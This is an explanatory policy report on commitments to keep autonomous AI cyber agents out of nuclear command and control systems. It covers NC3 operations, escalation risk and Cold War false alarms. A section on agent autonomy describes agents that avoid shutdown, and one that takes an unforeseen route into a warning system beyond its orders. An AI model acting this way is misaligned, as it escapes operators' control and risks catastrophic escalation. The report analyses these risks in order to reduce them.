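# Commitments to keep AI cyber agents away from nuclear command, control and communications systems

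## What nuclear command systems do and what autonomous cyber agents are

Under a commitment to keep AI cyber agents away from nuclear command systems, nuclear-armed states would promise not to let autonomous AI systems carry out cyber operations against the networks they use to watch for a nuclear attack and send launch orders. Those networks, with the sensors, command posts, procedures and people around them, make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Supporters of such an exclusion commitment worry especially that a government that finds an intruder in its NC3 might mistake spying for the start of a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces, or its ability to use them, before it can respond. The government might then act on that mistaken belief.

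Most of the public detail about NC3 concerns the United States. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American system as the people and equipment that allow a president to make informed nuclear decisions that the forces can carry out. It has more than 250 components and was never designed as a whole. The armed services added radars, satellites, aircraft and radio links one programme at a time from the 1950s onwards. The Pentagon gives the system five jobs: monitoring the situation, planning, supporting decisions, directing the forces after a decision, and keeping those forces trained and ready. Other nuclear-armed states publish less, though Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, thinks all of them probably run several overlapping command systems.

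### From a missile launch to a launch order

If Russia launched a missile from a silo, the satellites of the US Space-Based Infrared System would detect the heat of its exhaust within minutes. Ground radars would then track the missile through the middle of its flight. The main ones are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

Officers have to judge whether these signals amount to an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the system that combines the data relies on "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A fault that causes a false infrared reading is unlikely to produce a matching radar track at the same time. During the Cold War, the United States also kept the command that assessed attacks separate from the command that would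 carry out the response, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

If the signs hold up, a series of secure conference calls begins. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how participants use the first calls to assess the warning, later ones to coordinate a response as the evidence grows stronger, and the last to oversee the sending of orders. The calls connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. Each call follows a script. The president may join from a bunker under the White House, from Air Force One or from the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 used as a flying command post.

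Only the US president can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains in its paper on launch authority that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, although officers may question its legality. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president picks a plan or, if there is time, asks Strategic Command for an alternative. He proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".

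The Pentagon command center and Strategic Command then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code addressed to the crews. They send it by several routes at once because an attack might cut some of them. Satellites and ultra-high-frequency radio carry the message, and so do E-6B aircraft, which trail long wire antennas to transmit at very low frequencies. These frequencies penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive the order without surfacing. Each crew checks the message against sealed codes it already holds, and two people must confirm it and act together. Most US weapons also have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents arming without the right code. If the command centers on the ground are destroyed, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct the operation, and an E-6B crew can send launch commands directly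 to the land-based missiles.

The last stage is quick. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service (2024) paper on launch authority quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control, who estimated that the war room would execute an order in about a minute. For an immediate response, he estimated that land-based missiles would take two minutes to fire and submarines 15. He added that nobody could reverse the order.

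### "Always" and "never"

US officials summarize the duties of NC3 as "always" and "never". The system must always carry out a nuclear order from the president, whatever the conditions, and must never allow a weapon to go off by accident or without such an order. Specialists call these duties positive and negative control.

Safeguards against unauthorized launch can also prevent an authorized one. A lock, a second key and a code each add a step that can fail when a president wants to launch. Fear of hacking can lead a state to weaken these safeguards. Acton points out that a state may remove its electronic locks if it suspects an enemy could tamper with them to block a genuine order. It may also give lower-ranking officers launch authority in advance, in case the links to the capital fail. Either measure makes retaliation more certain and an unauthorized or mistaken launch more likely.

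Time is the other constraint. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Under launch on warning, a state may fire its own missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, so the sequence from sensor to crew has to fit inside the flight time. Detection, conference calls and passing on the order take up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the evidence, review the options and decide.

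Launching this early is meant to get a response off before incoming warheads destroy the missiles in their silos or the command system. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would do so. Hays lists this option alongside two slower ones, waiting for the first detonations and riding out the entire attack. Critics of prompt launch say that haste could start a war by mistake, since US sensors gave false warnings several times during the Cold War. They argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

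That answer depends on the president's confidence that waiting is safe. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, but they need an order. A government that doubts its communication links cannot be sure that a later order will reach them, which restores much of the pressure to act quickly.

### Spying, disruption and falsification

Acton divides cyber operations against nuclear forces and their command systems into espionage, which copies data without otherwise harming the system, and attack, which typically damages the availability or integrity of data. For NC3, these two kinds of damage differ enough to name separately, as disruption, which keeps data or orders from getting through, and falsification, which changes them.

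Spying inside an adversary's command network could reveal things that no practical number of satellites could, such as the position of mobile missile launchers from hour to hour. A state might want this knowledge for defence, to detect preparations for an attack, but the same knowledge would also help it hunt down the launchers. Jon Lindsay, in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, therefore sees an incentive to penetrate NC3 for intelligence in peacetime and for strikes on nuclear forces in wartime.

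Acton thinks a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down a nuclear command system is fanciful. States keep spare links, and given enough time they could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to pass an order. The most he would expect is a "pause button", which would probably delay some forces longer than others. A pause could still matter a great deal to a government with ten minutes to decide. The victim might not recognise it as an attack, because lost data can look like a malfunction.

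Stuxnet is a well-known precedent for falsification outside NC3. The malware, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, also fed the plant's operators reassuring readings while the machines broke. In a warning network, false data could hide a real attack or invent one. Andrew Futter, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, cites a commission on nuclear risk that asked whether outsiders could trick early-warning networks into reporting an attack. Using two kinds of sensor is a partial defence, since an intruder would have to forge a heat signature and a radar track that agree, or reach the point where the two data streams meet. A forged launch order would have to get past the sealed codes and the two-person rule, so corrupting the warning is probably the easier way to cause a wrong decision.

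Lindsay stresses that it is hard to gain remote access to NC3, let alone covert control of it, and Acton considers its networks among the most secure anywhere. Old analogue equipment also gives hackers fewer ways to attack. But the United States is now replacing that equipment with digital systems, and Hays sees growing exposure where old and new components meet. Some of the satellites and networks also carry conventional military traffic, an overlap that specialists call entanglement, so an attacker may break into them for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

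Whatever the aim of the operation, the intruder first finds a weakness in the system or in the supply chain for its parts, then gets code onto a machine and keeps it hidden. The code's effects depend on its instructions and the permissions it can obtain. Code that lets an intruder read a sensor feed may also let them block or alter it, if the code can write as well as read. Militaries may plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant for use in a crisis.

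A defender who discovers such code has to work out its purpose, which can take longer than the crisis allows. In Acton's view, even establishing that the code can only spy offers little reassurance, because the intruder can send something more harmful by the same route until the defender finds and closes the hole. In a foreword to *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), a joint American and Chinese study by Levite, Lyu and colleagues, Thomas Carothers wrote that officials who cannot tell what an intruder intends "may well assume the worst".

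### What makes a cyber agent autonomous

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a cyber operation over many steps without a human approving each one. Ordinary malware also runs unattended, but it follows instructions written in advance. An agent examines what it has found, chooses the next step and changes its plan when a step fails.

The strong version of an autonomous cyber agent is called a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent". It must be able to run an operation from beginning to end without human supervision. This means it must be skilled enough at intrusion to carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or longer. It must also be able to keep the operation going, which includes setting up servers, obtaining computing power, coordinating copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.

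The minimum level of skill comes from a five-step scale of attackers devised by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. An agent qualifies at the third step, which corresponds to about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million, roughly the resources of a major ransomware gang. The fifth step covers the most capable states' top-priority operations, each with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. An agent could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to break into a missile-warning network.

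A human team using AI tools can look much like an autonomous agent from outside. The team may have a model scan networks and write attack code, but a person reads the results and decides where to go next. If the files on a compromised server are about missile warning, that person can see the problem and stop. An autonomous agent must detect the problem itself, unless its operators have already set limits that keep it away from such systems. Real operations already fall between these two cases, with AI performing most steps and people making a few of the decisions.

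An agent can be autonomous in this sense and still be subject to human authorization, a rule that a named person must approve an operation before it starts. An officer can approve the mission and leave every later choice to the agent.

### Two promises about AI and nuclear weapons

In discussions of AI and nuclear weapons, governments have mostly considered a promise that a human, not an AI system, will decide whether to use a state's own nuclear weapons. This has been US policy since 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle in 2024. An exclusion commitment instead concerns what a state's cyber agents may do inside other states' command systems.

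In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire says people sometimes misstate the human-control promise as "no AI in NC3", a reading he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI throughout American NC3, especially in early warning and detection, but wants the president to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) agrees that humans must make that decision. He worries more about AI in the surrounding intelligence systems and sensors, because it may shape what leaders believe before they decide, perhaps without their knowing that AI was involved.

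A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions does not bar a state from sending agents into a rival's warning network. A state could also automate its own launch decisions while keeping its agents out of foreign NC3. Human control offers little protection against an intruder. If a foreign agent has altered the satellite and radar data, a human president still makes the decision, but has under ten minutes to make it and relies on false evidence.

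## Why a cyber intrusion can look like the start of a nuclear first strike

The case for an exclusion commitment starts from the risk that a government will mistake spying for preparation for a nuclear strike. A state planning a first strike would have good reason to interfere with its enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems beforehand. A defender who finds an intruder in those systems cannot tell from the access alone whether the intruder came to spy or to attack. If the defender waits to find out, it may lose its ability to retaliate. If all of this holds in the same crisis, the defender might escalate against an enemy that was not planning a strike.

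### What a first strike would need from a cyber operation

An attacker could hardly expect to destroy every weapon of a large nuclear power. The more realistic aim is damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible before launch and using missile defences to intercept the rest. Acton notes that the United States openly says it would try to do this in a nuclear war. Analysts believe Russia has a similar doctrine, and India may be moving towards one.

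Cyber operations could help an attacker carry out a nuclear first strike. If the attacker blinds the warning system just before striking, the victim may not launch its missiles in time to save them. If the attacker delays the victim's launch orders, it has longer to hunt for the weapons that survived. The victim's retaliation would also be less coordinated, which would make its missiles easier to intercept.

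The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* describes how the US Air Force worried during the Cold War about nuclear attacks on Washington, the telephone network, the power grid and the command centers. It adds that the US military still fully expects to attack enemy communications in a war, and that military plans take no account of the escalation that might follow.

Experts disagree about whether a cyber attack could disable nuclear command systems. Three Russian specialists, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), thought that the command systems of strategic nuclear forces were probably not vulnerable, because they are isolated and well protected. They were less confident about the radio channels that control early-warning satellites. They thought an attacker who disabled those channels, or used them to create a false warning, could start an unintended nuclear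 war. Another Russian scholar, whom Acton quotes, considered cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to nuclear forces, since they might paralyse the entire command system. The risk of escalation depends less on which of them is right than on what governments believe. A leader who expects a disarming attack will feel pressure to act early, even if the attack would have failed.

A state planning a first strike is therefore likely to break into its rival's systems beforehand, but finding an intrusion does not mean a strike is likely, because states also break in for other reasons. According to Levite and colleagues, a government may want early warning of an attack, reassurance that nobody is preparing one, or enough detail to judge whether a rival's nuclear alert is defensive. It may even want the rival to discover the intrusion, so that the rival loses confidence in its own systems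 and behaves more cautiously.

### Why access does not reveal purpose

A country can build and test a missile on its own territory, but it has to prepare a serious cyber attack largely inside the victim's network, because the code must fit the particular machines it will disrupt. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, study this groundwork, which the US military calls operational preparation of the environment. The intruders map the network, look for weaknesses and secure a way back in, often over months or years. Spies take much the same steps. Hackers studied Ukraine's power companies at length before they cut off the electricity in 2015, and some evidence suggests they originally broke in only to collect information.

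A defender can look for clues to whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. An intruder who broke in shortly before a crisis may want to influence it, and one who made little effort to hide may have meant to act at once. Small trial attacks, or a burst of traffic between the intruder's hidden code and its controllers, could also point to an attack. But routine spying produces bursts of traffic too, and an attack can come without one. The type of network sometimes helps, since a power station's control system holds few secrets and is a more natural target for sabotage. It doesn't help with NC3, which is as valuable to a spy as to a saboteur.

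The intruder would struggle to clear up the confusion. To reassure the victim, it would have to admit that it was in the network, and the victim could use that admission to throw it out. The victim would also have little reason to trust a promise only to watch, because the same access could be used to attack. A veteran cyber operator quoted by Levite and colleagues said "when you are in, you are in", and a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, cited by Buchanan and Cunningham, describes the switch from surveillance to attack as a matter of pressing a key.

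The defender's investigators need to know whether they are looking at a technical fault, an accident or an attack. If it is an attack, they need to know who launched it, who authorized it, which systems it reached and whether worse is to come. Levite and colleagues think that even a long investigation rarely answers all these questions.

Acton describes two situations, besides spying, that a defender might mistake for an enemy attack on its nuclear forces. Malware that an enemy aims at the defender's conventional forces may spread by accident into its nuclear systems, or a third country may have planted the code. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American NC3, so US officials who found an intruder during a confrontation with one of them might blame the wrong government. Working out who was responsible takes time, and in a crisis leaders may assume it was the country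 they are already confronting.

A government could make this mistake even if there were no intrusion. A well-designed cyber attack might stay hidden until the victim tried to launch a weapon and failed. A government that believes this won't be much reassured by finding no sign of an intrusion, and it may blame the enemy when an ageing component fails. Officials learn that a warning of incoming missiles was false when no missiles arrive, but no similar event would show them that they were wrong to suspect hidden code.

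Acton adds that an intruder discovered in a network is more alarming than a spy satellite overhead. States try to hide their missile launchers from satellites and rarely find out whether the camouflage worked. When they catch an intruder in a command network, they know that at least one defence has failed, and they may worry that the enemy has already learned where their weapons are.

### Why waiting can seem dangerous

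Crisis instability is the pressure to use nuclear weapons, or take some other drastic step, for fear of losing them. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) explains why this pressure would be strongest in Beijing and Moscow. Both governments have long feared an American nuclear first strike, and they increasingly fear a non-nuclear one. They doubt that Washington would believe their threats to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and they worry that US missile defences could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Washington is unlikely, for now, to fear that China or Russia could disarm it.

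Buchanan and Cunningham give four reasons why leaders who discover an intrusion in a crisis might choose to use force. They may want to strike while their own military systems still work. They may treat the intrusion as proof of hostile intentions they already suspected. Their surprise may turn to anger, which makes people more willing to take risks. And if no network specialist is in the room, senior officials may be alarmed by something a specialist would consider routine.

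Buchanan and Cunningham use "force" to mean any cyber or physical attack, which could fall far short of nuclear war. Acton, Li and Zhao also expect a frightened government to begin with smaller steps. Russia might send its mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use. If the United States attacked its warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice. In extreme circumstances, it might carry out a limited nuclear strike to scare the United States into backing down. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and its analysts trust that pledge more than foreigners do, but it might still disperse its mobile missiles.

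The smaller steps are dangerous because a rival can mistake them for preparations to attack. A government disperses its missiles so that they will survive a strike, but it would also disperse them before using them. The rival may respond by putting its own forces on alert, which gives both sides more reason to expect an attack.

### How entanglement widens the danger

Because of entanglement, a state can set off fears of a nuclear first strike even when it has no interest in its enemy's nuclear forces. Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), the most influential treatment of the problem, uses the word broadly to cover both the role of nuclear command systems in non-nuclear operations and their vulnerability to non-nuclear weapons.

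*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) identifies four trends that have increased the risk of mistaking an attack on command systems for the start of a nuclear strike. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, now pose a greater threat to those systems. The United States relies more on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, and China and Russia probably do too. American budget cuts after the Cold War left fewer spare systems. All three countries have also drawn up plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's command and communications.

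NATO's position in the Baltic states shows how such plans come about. When Acton wrote, the alliance had few troops there and relied on sending reinforcements quickly. To give them time to arrive, the United States would probably have to strike targets deep inside Russia, including command systems. A commander could order those strikes for purely conventional reasons and still damage the network that Russia would need in a nuclear war. Acton calls this an incidental attack.

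His companion brief, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018), gives an example in the other direction. The US satellites that warn of nuclear attack also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. If those defences were stopping Russian conventional missiles aimed at Europe, Moscow might attack the warning system to get its missiles through. Washington might then conclude that Russia was preparing a limited nuclear strike on the United States. Acton calls this error misinterpreted warning, and it can occur even if Washington does not fear for the survival of its nuclear forces.

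US leaders might also worry about losing the ability to limit the damage in a nuclear war. They would need working satellites and sensors to find mobile missiles and guide US defences. If China began to degrade those systems during a conventional war, US leaders might fear that what Acton calls the damage-limitation window would close before the war turned nuclear. They might act before it closed, perhaps by attacking anti-satellite weapons deep inside China.

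These examples involve physical attacks, but cyber operations raise the same problems and are harder to interpret. The damage to a destroyed radar is obvious, whereas officials who find code on a network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces have to work out what it does as well as which mission it was meant to affect. Levite and colleagues expected this to become harder because the US military was planning to link its sensors and communications across all the services, and defence officials had said that the new network would be "intertwined" with NC3. China may run its conventional and nuclear missiles through one command system. Given the secrecy around such systems, the intruder may not know that a network has a nuclear role.

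### The evidence from the United States and China

Nobody has seen how Washington and Beijing would handle such a discovery in a military crisis. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, the two countries had not had a military crisis since beginning to develop cyber weapons in the mid-2000s. They therefore searched leaders' speeches, military textbooks and rules for approving operations for signs that each government understood the danger and had prepared for it.

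They found that American officials knew of the risk but were increasingly confident that they could manage it. A secret directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even one that only collected intelligence. In 2018 President Trump gave military commanders more freedom, and US Cyber Command argued that its operations would not provoke armed conflict.

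Chinese military texts noted that cyber spying and cyber attacks use the same techniques, but they did not discuss what might happen if an adversary mistook one for the other in a crisis. The 2013 textbook described cyber reconnaissance as unlikely to cause a crisis or war. Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign of Chinese procedures for managing the risk. The United States had a crisis hotline with Russia dedicated to cyber incidents, but none with China.

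The silence in the Chinese texts is hard to interpret. Planners may have overlooked the danger or considered it too small to discuss. Buchanan and Cunningham think planners probably overlooked it, but they admit that their evidence also fits the second explanation. They conclude that the evidence neither clearly supports the theory of inadvertent escalation nor shows that the risk is a myth.

### How much an intrusion should change a defender's mind

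Probability theory can make the defender's problem more precise. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a strike after an intrusion comes to light:

P(strike | intrusion) = P(intrusion | strike) × P(strike) ÷ P(intrusion)

Here P(strike) is the chance the government assigned to a first strike before it found the intruder. P(intrusion | strike) is the chance of finding an intruder if a strike is coming, and P(intrusion) is the chance of finding one whether or not a strike is coming.

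The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the government initially puts the chance of a first strike against it at 2%. It would find an intruder 80% of the time if a strike were coming, and 10% of the time if not. In 1,000 such crises, it would find an intruder in 16 of the 20 that involve a strike and in 98 of the 980 that don't. A strike would therefore follow 16 of the 114 discoveries, so finding an intruder should raise the government's estimate from 2% to about 14%.

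The government now considers a strike seven times as likely as it did before the discovery, but it still puts the chance at only about one in seven.

Now suppose that cheap AI agents make spying much more common, so that the government finds an intruder in 40% of the crises in which no strike is coming. It would then find intruders in 408 of 1,000 crises, and a strike would still follow in 16 of those. The chance that a strike follows a discovery would fall to about 4%, but the government would make more than three times as many discoveries as before.

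Whether the second situation is safer depends on what the government does when an alarm sounds. A rational government responds if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Let B be the benefit of a response if a strike is coming, and C the harm it does if none is. The government therefore responds when the chance of a strike is greater than C ÷ (B + C). The ratios in this table are also invented, but their order is realistic, since a government can call missiles back to base but not back from flight.

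| Response | Cost if no strike is coming, compared with benefit if one is | Chance of a strike needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing forces | 1 to 30 | about 3% |
| Delegating launch authority | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Launching | 10 to 1 | about 91% |

On these figures, no intrusion comes close to justifying a launch. At a 14% chance of a first strike, the government would disperse its forces and delegate launch authority. At 4%, it would only disperse its forces, but it would do so in about 41% of crises instead of 11%. In nearly all of those crises no strike would be coming, and a nervous rival would be watching the forces disperse.

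This assumes that the government knows how common harmless intrusions have become. If AI agents spread quickly, it may keep treating each intrusion it discovers as a 14% chance of war after the true chance has fallen to 4%. It would then delegate launch authority in 408 of 1,000 crises, while a government that knew the true chance would delegate it in none.

The government's initial estimate of the chance of a first strike also matters, so an intrusion that would cause little concern in a quiet year could be very alarming in the middle of a war. In a severe crisis, the government might put that chance at 10% before finding an intrusion. Finding one would raise it to about 47% if harmless intrusions were rare, and to 18% if they were common.

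Entanglement gives the defender one reason for calm. When a network also serves conventional forces, an enemy has more reasons to break into it that are unrelated to a first strike. Acton argues that officials who understand this are less likely to respond provocatively, and making them aware of it is one of the easiest precautions he recommends.

### What autonomous agents might add

A shortage of skilled people has limited the number of cyber operations a state can run. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, published in 2026, argues that autonomous agents would ease this limit. One deployment might do the work of an organization, with many copies attacking different targets at once. States could then target more military systems, and each operation is another chance to reach one with a nuclear role. This is the main reason to expect the rise in harmless intrusions assumed in the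 second Bayes calculation.

Agents may also fail in ways their operators do not foresee, because they choose their own route. An agent ordered to disrupt an air-defence network may find an easier way in through a connected warning system and take it before any human has considered what that system does. Commanders may overestimate how well they can predict an agent's behaviour, or deploy it in a crisis despite their doubts because no other weapon can do what it does.

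Speed makes such errors harder to correct. The Just Security article attributes the restraint of past cyber conflict partly to human operators who could pause, redirect or abort an operation. An agent that moves through a network in minutes leaves less time for anyone to notice that it has entered the wrong system. The other side may already have detected the intrusion when the agent's owners learn of it.

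Autonomy also makes intent harder to judge. When human hackers enter a warning network, somebody decided to go there, and intelligence agencies can try to learn who and why. If an AI agent enters on its own, there may have been no such decision. The state that launched it could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but this would do little to reassure the victim, which has heard similar denials from governments that were lying. Even an honest government might be unable to predict what its agent would do next.

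The danger is probably greatest with states that know little about their rivals' NC3. The United States and China have large intelligence services that can identify networks connected to nuclear systems and tell their operators to avoid them. A less capable state, or a criminal group, may not know which networks to avoid. If its agent broke into a nuclear system during a confrontation between two other countries, those countries might blame each other.

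This argument remains theoretical, and autonomy could also reduce some of the risk. A commander can give every copy of an agent the same list of forbidden networks, whereas human teams may interpret their orders differently. That helps only if the list is complete and the agent follows it reliably.

### Reasons to doubt the theory

Many scholars of cyber conflict think that fears of escalation are exaggerated. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* sums up decades of research as showing that digital conflict does not typically lead to escalation. Lonergan and Lonergan's explanation, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, is that serious cyber attacks are difficult to carry out, unreliable, and usually limited in the damage they do. They also argue that secrecy gives leaders time to think and reduces public pressure to retaliate, and that a state with valuable access to a rival's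 network may prefer to keep spying rather than reveal itself by attacking. Buchanan and Cunningham cite a survey in which Americans were less willing to support retaliation for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

These are good reasons to think governments will rarely use a cyber operation to start a war on purpose, but they apply less to a war that starts through a misunderstanding in NC3. Lonergan and Lonergan themselves make an exception for a narrow set of conditions that arise because conventional and nuclear forces depend on one another. A victim can tolerate the theft of personnel files because it knows the damage is limited, but it cannot be sure of that when the intruder is in its warning system.

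The past may also be a poor guide to a crisis between major powers. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that in the 2010s China had a strong reason not to fight over an intrusion, however threatening it seemed, because the United States had far superior conventional forces. China's restraint may therefore be poor evidence about cyber operations. That reason weakens as the military balance evens out.

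Another objection is that no sane leader would act on an intrusion alone. A country preparing a first strike would probably take other steps too, such as moving submarines, putting bombers on alert and sheltering its own leaders. The defender would look for these signs before acting.

Other intelligence could lower the 14% chance of a strike from the first Bayes calculation. Suppose that intelligence would miss the preparations for a real strike only 10% of the time, and would show nothing alarming in 90% of the crises where no strike was coming. If it shows nothing alarming, the chance of a strike falls to just under 2%, about where it stood before the government found the intruder.

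That result depends on trusting the other intelligence. If the intruder may have tampered with the sensors, their failure to detect preparations is weaker evidence that no strike is coming. Suppose the government now thinks the sensors would miss half of all real preparations instead of a tenth. If they detect nothing, the chance of a strike is then about 8%, which on the earlier figures is still enough to justify dispersing forces. An intruder in a warning system therefore causes alarm and also weakens the evidence that could reassure the government. The government may still have human spies, allied sensors and its own submarine patrols, and the problem is less severe when its sources are independent of one another.

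The remaining objection is that a government that is sure it can retaliate after any attack has little reason to hurry. US submarines on patrol give Washington much of that confidence. Acton notes that even commanders ashore don't know their exact positions, so a spy in the command network could not learn them there. China has been building a larger and more varied nuclear force. Levite and colleagues think this could be stabilizing, because more of its weapons would survive a first strike. They also warn that new forces could give hackers more ways in and make Chinese leaders more anxious.

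Survivable weapons reduce the pressure to launch early, but they do not rule out escalation. In a preface later added to *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton explained that his argument does not depend on the United States being able to disarm China or Russia, which he does not believe it can do now or in the foreseeable future. The United States plans for damage limitation anyway. Political leaders may not understand how badly it would probably go, and could escalate to preserve the option.

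## What false alarms, known flaws and past operations show

No public record describes a government discovering an intruder in its nuclear command, control and communications systems during a nuclear crisis, so the evidence has to come from related cases: false warnings of attack, a fault that cut crews off from their missiles, weaknesses that investigators found in time, and operations that states reportedly ran against a rival's command system or missiles. The false warnings are the best documented.

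### The American warning errors of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number at 1,400 missiles. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed the live displays. The same picture reached the Pentagon's command center and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

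Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode in a report to President Carter, which the White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officials dismissed the alarm in under six minutes by Brown's account, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight.

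Brown also wrote that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear force, whereas Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that the bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown is the better source here because he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands' own reports, though he had reasons to reassure the president. The cause remains unknown. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after months of tests that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. His staff had full access to their own machines, and no enemy was hiding evidence from them.

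The alarms of 1980 had a simpler cause, a failing computer chip reportedly worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Brown described the results to Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. A flying command post in the Pacific took off. It took 32 minutes to end the conference that assessed the threat.

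The officers had stopped believing the numbers much earlier. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives three reasons, based on interviews with Air Force personnel: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and each command post was seeing something different. NORAD's own screens stayed clear, but it had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts, so it could not see the error they were asking about.

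Odom recorded two more alarms from this period, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) and *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), bringing the total to at least six within about eight months.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile, due to land off Oregon | One radar had picked up a falling rocket body | Unclear |
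| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Test data on live screens | Six to eight minutes |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile whose track might reach Alaska, Canada or Oregon | A Soviet training launch | Five minutes |
| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at one post, 9,000 at another | Computer fault | Six seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | The same fault | 32 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles | The same fault | 17 minutes |

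The last alarm came after engineers had installed a software fix meant to catch the error. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and called the situation "very serious". He remained sure that people would stop any irreversible step.

Doubtful signals were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in 18 months to judge whether something threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 about harmless events. Four times, officers went on to the next stage, which brings in senior commanders, but they never reached the stage that brings in the president. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, used stronger language, saying that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis".

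Both judgements may be right, because the senators were asking about an American launch and the alerts also worried Moscow. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. A US defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

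The most famous story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, eventually put at 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called back to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed the episode in November 1979, and Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the screens showed 2,020 missiles. But Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and neither Brown's memo nor the Senate report mentions the call.

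### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service less than a year earlier reported one missile launch from the United States and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no malfunction. But the satellite's visual picture did not show a launch, and he reported the alarm as false. He later said that he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and did not yet trust the new system. By his account, he could relax only after the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes later. Investigators blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult light.

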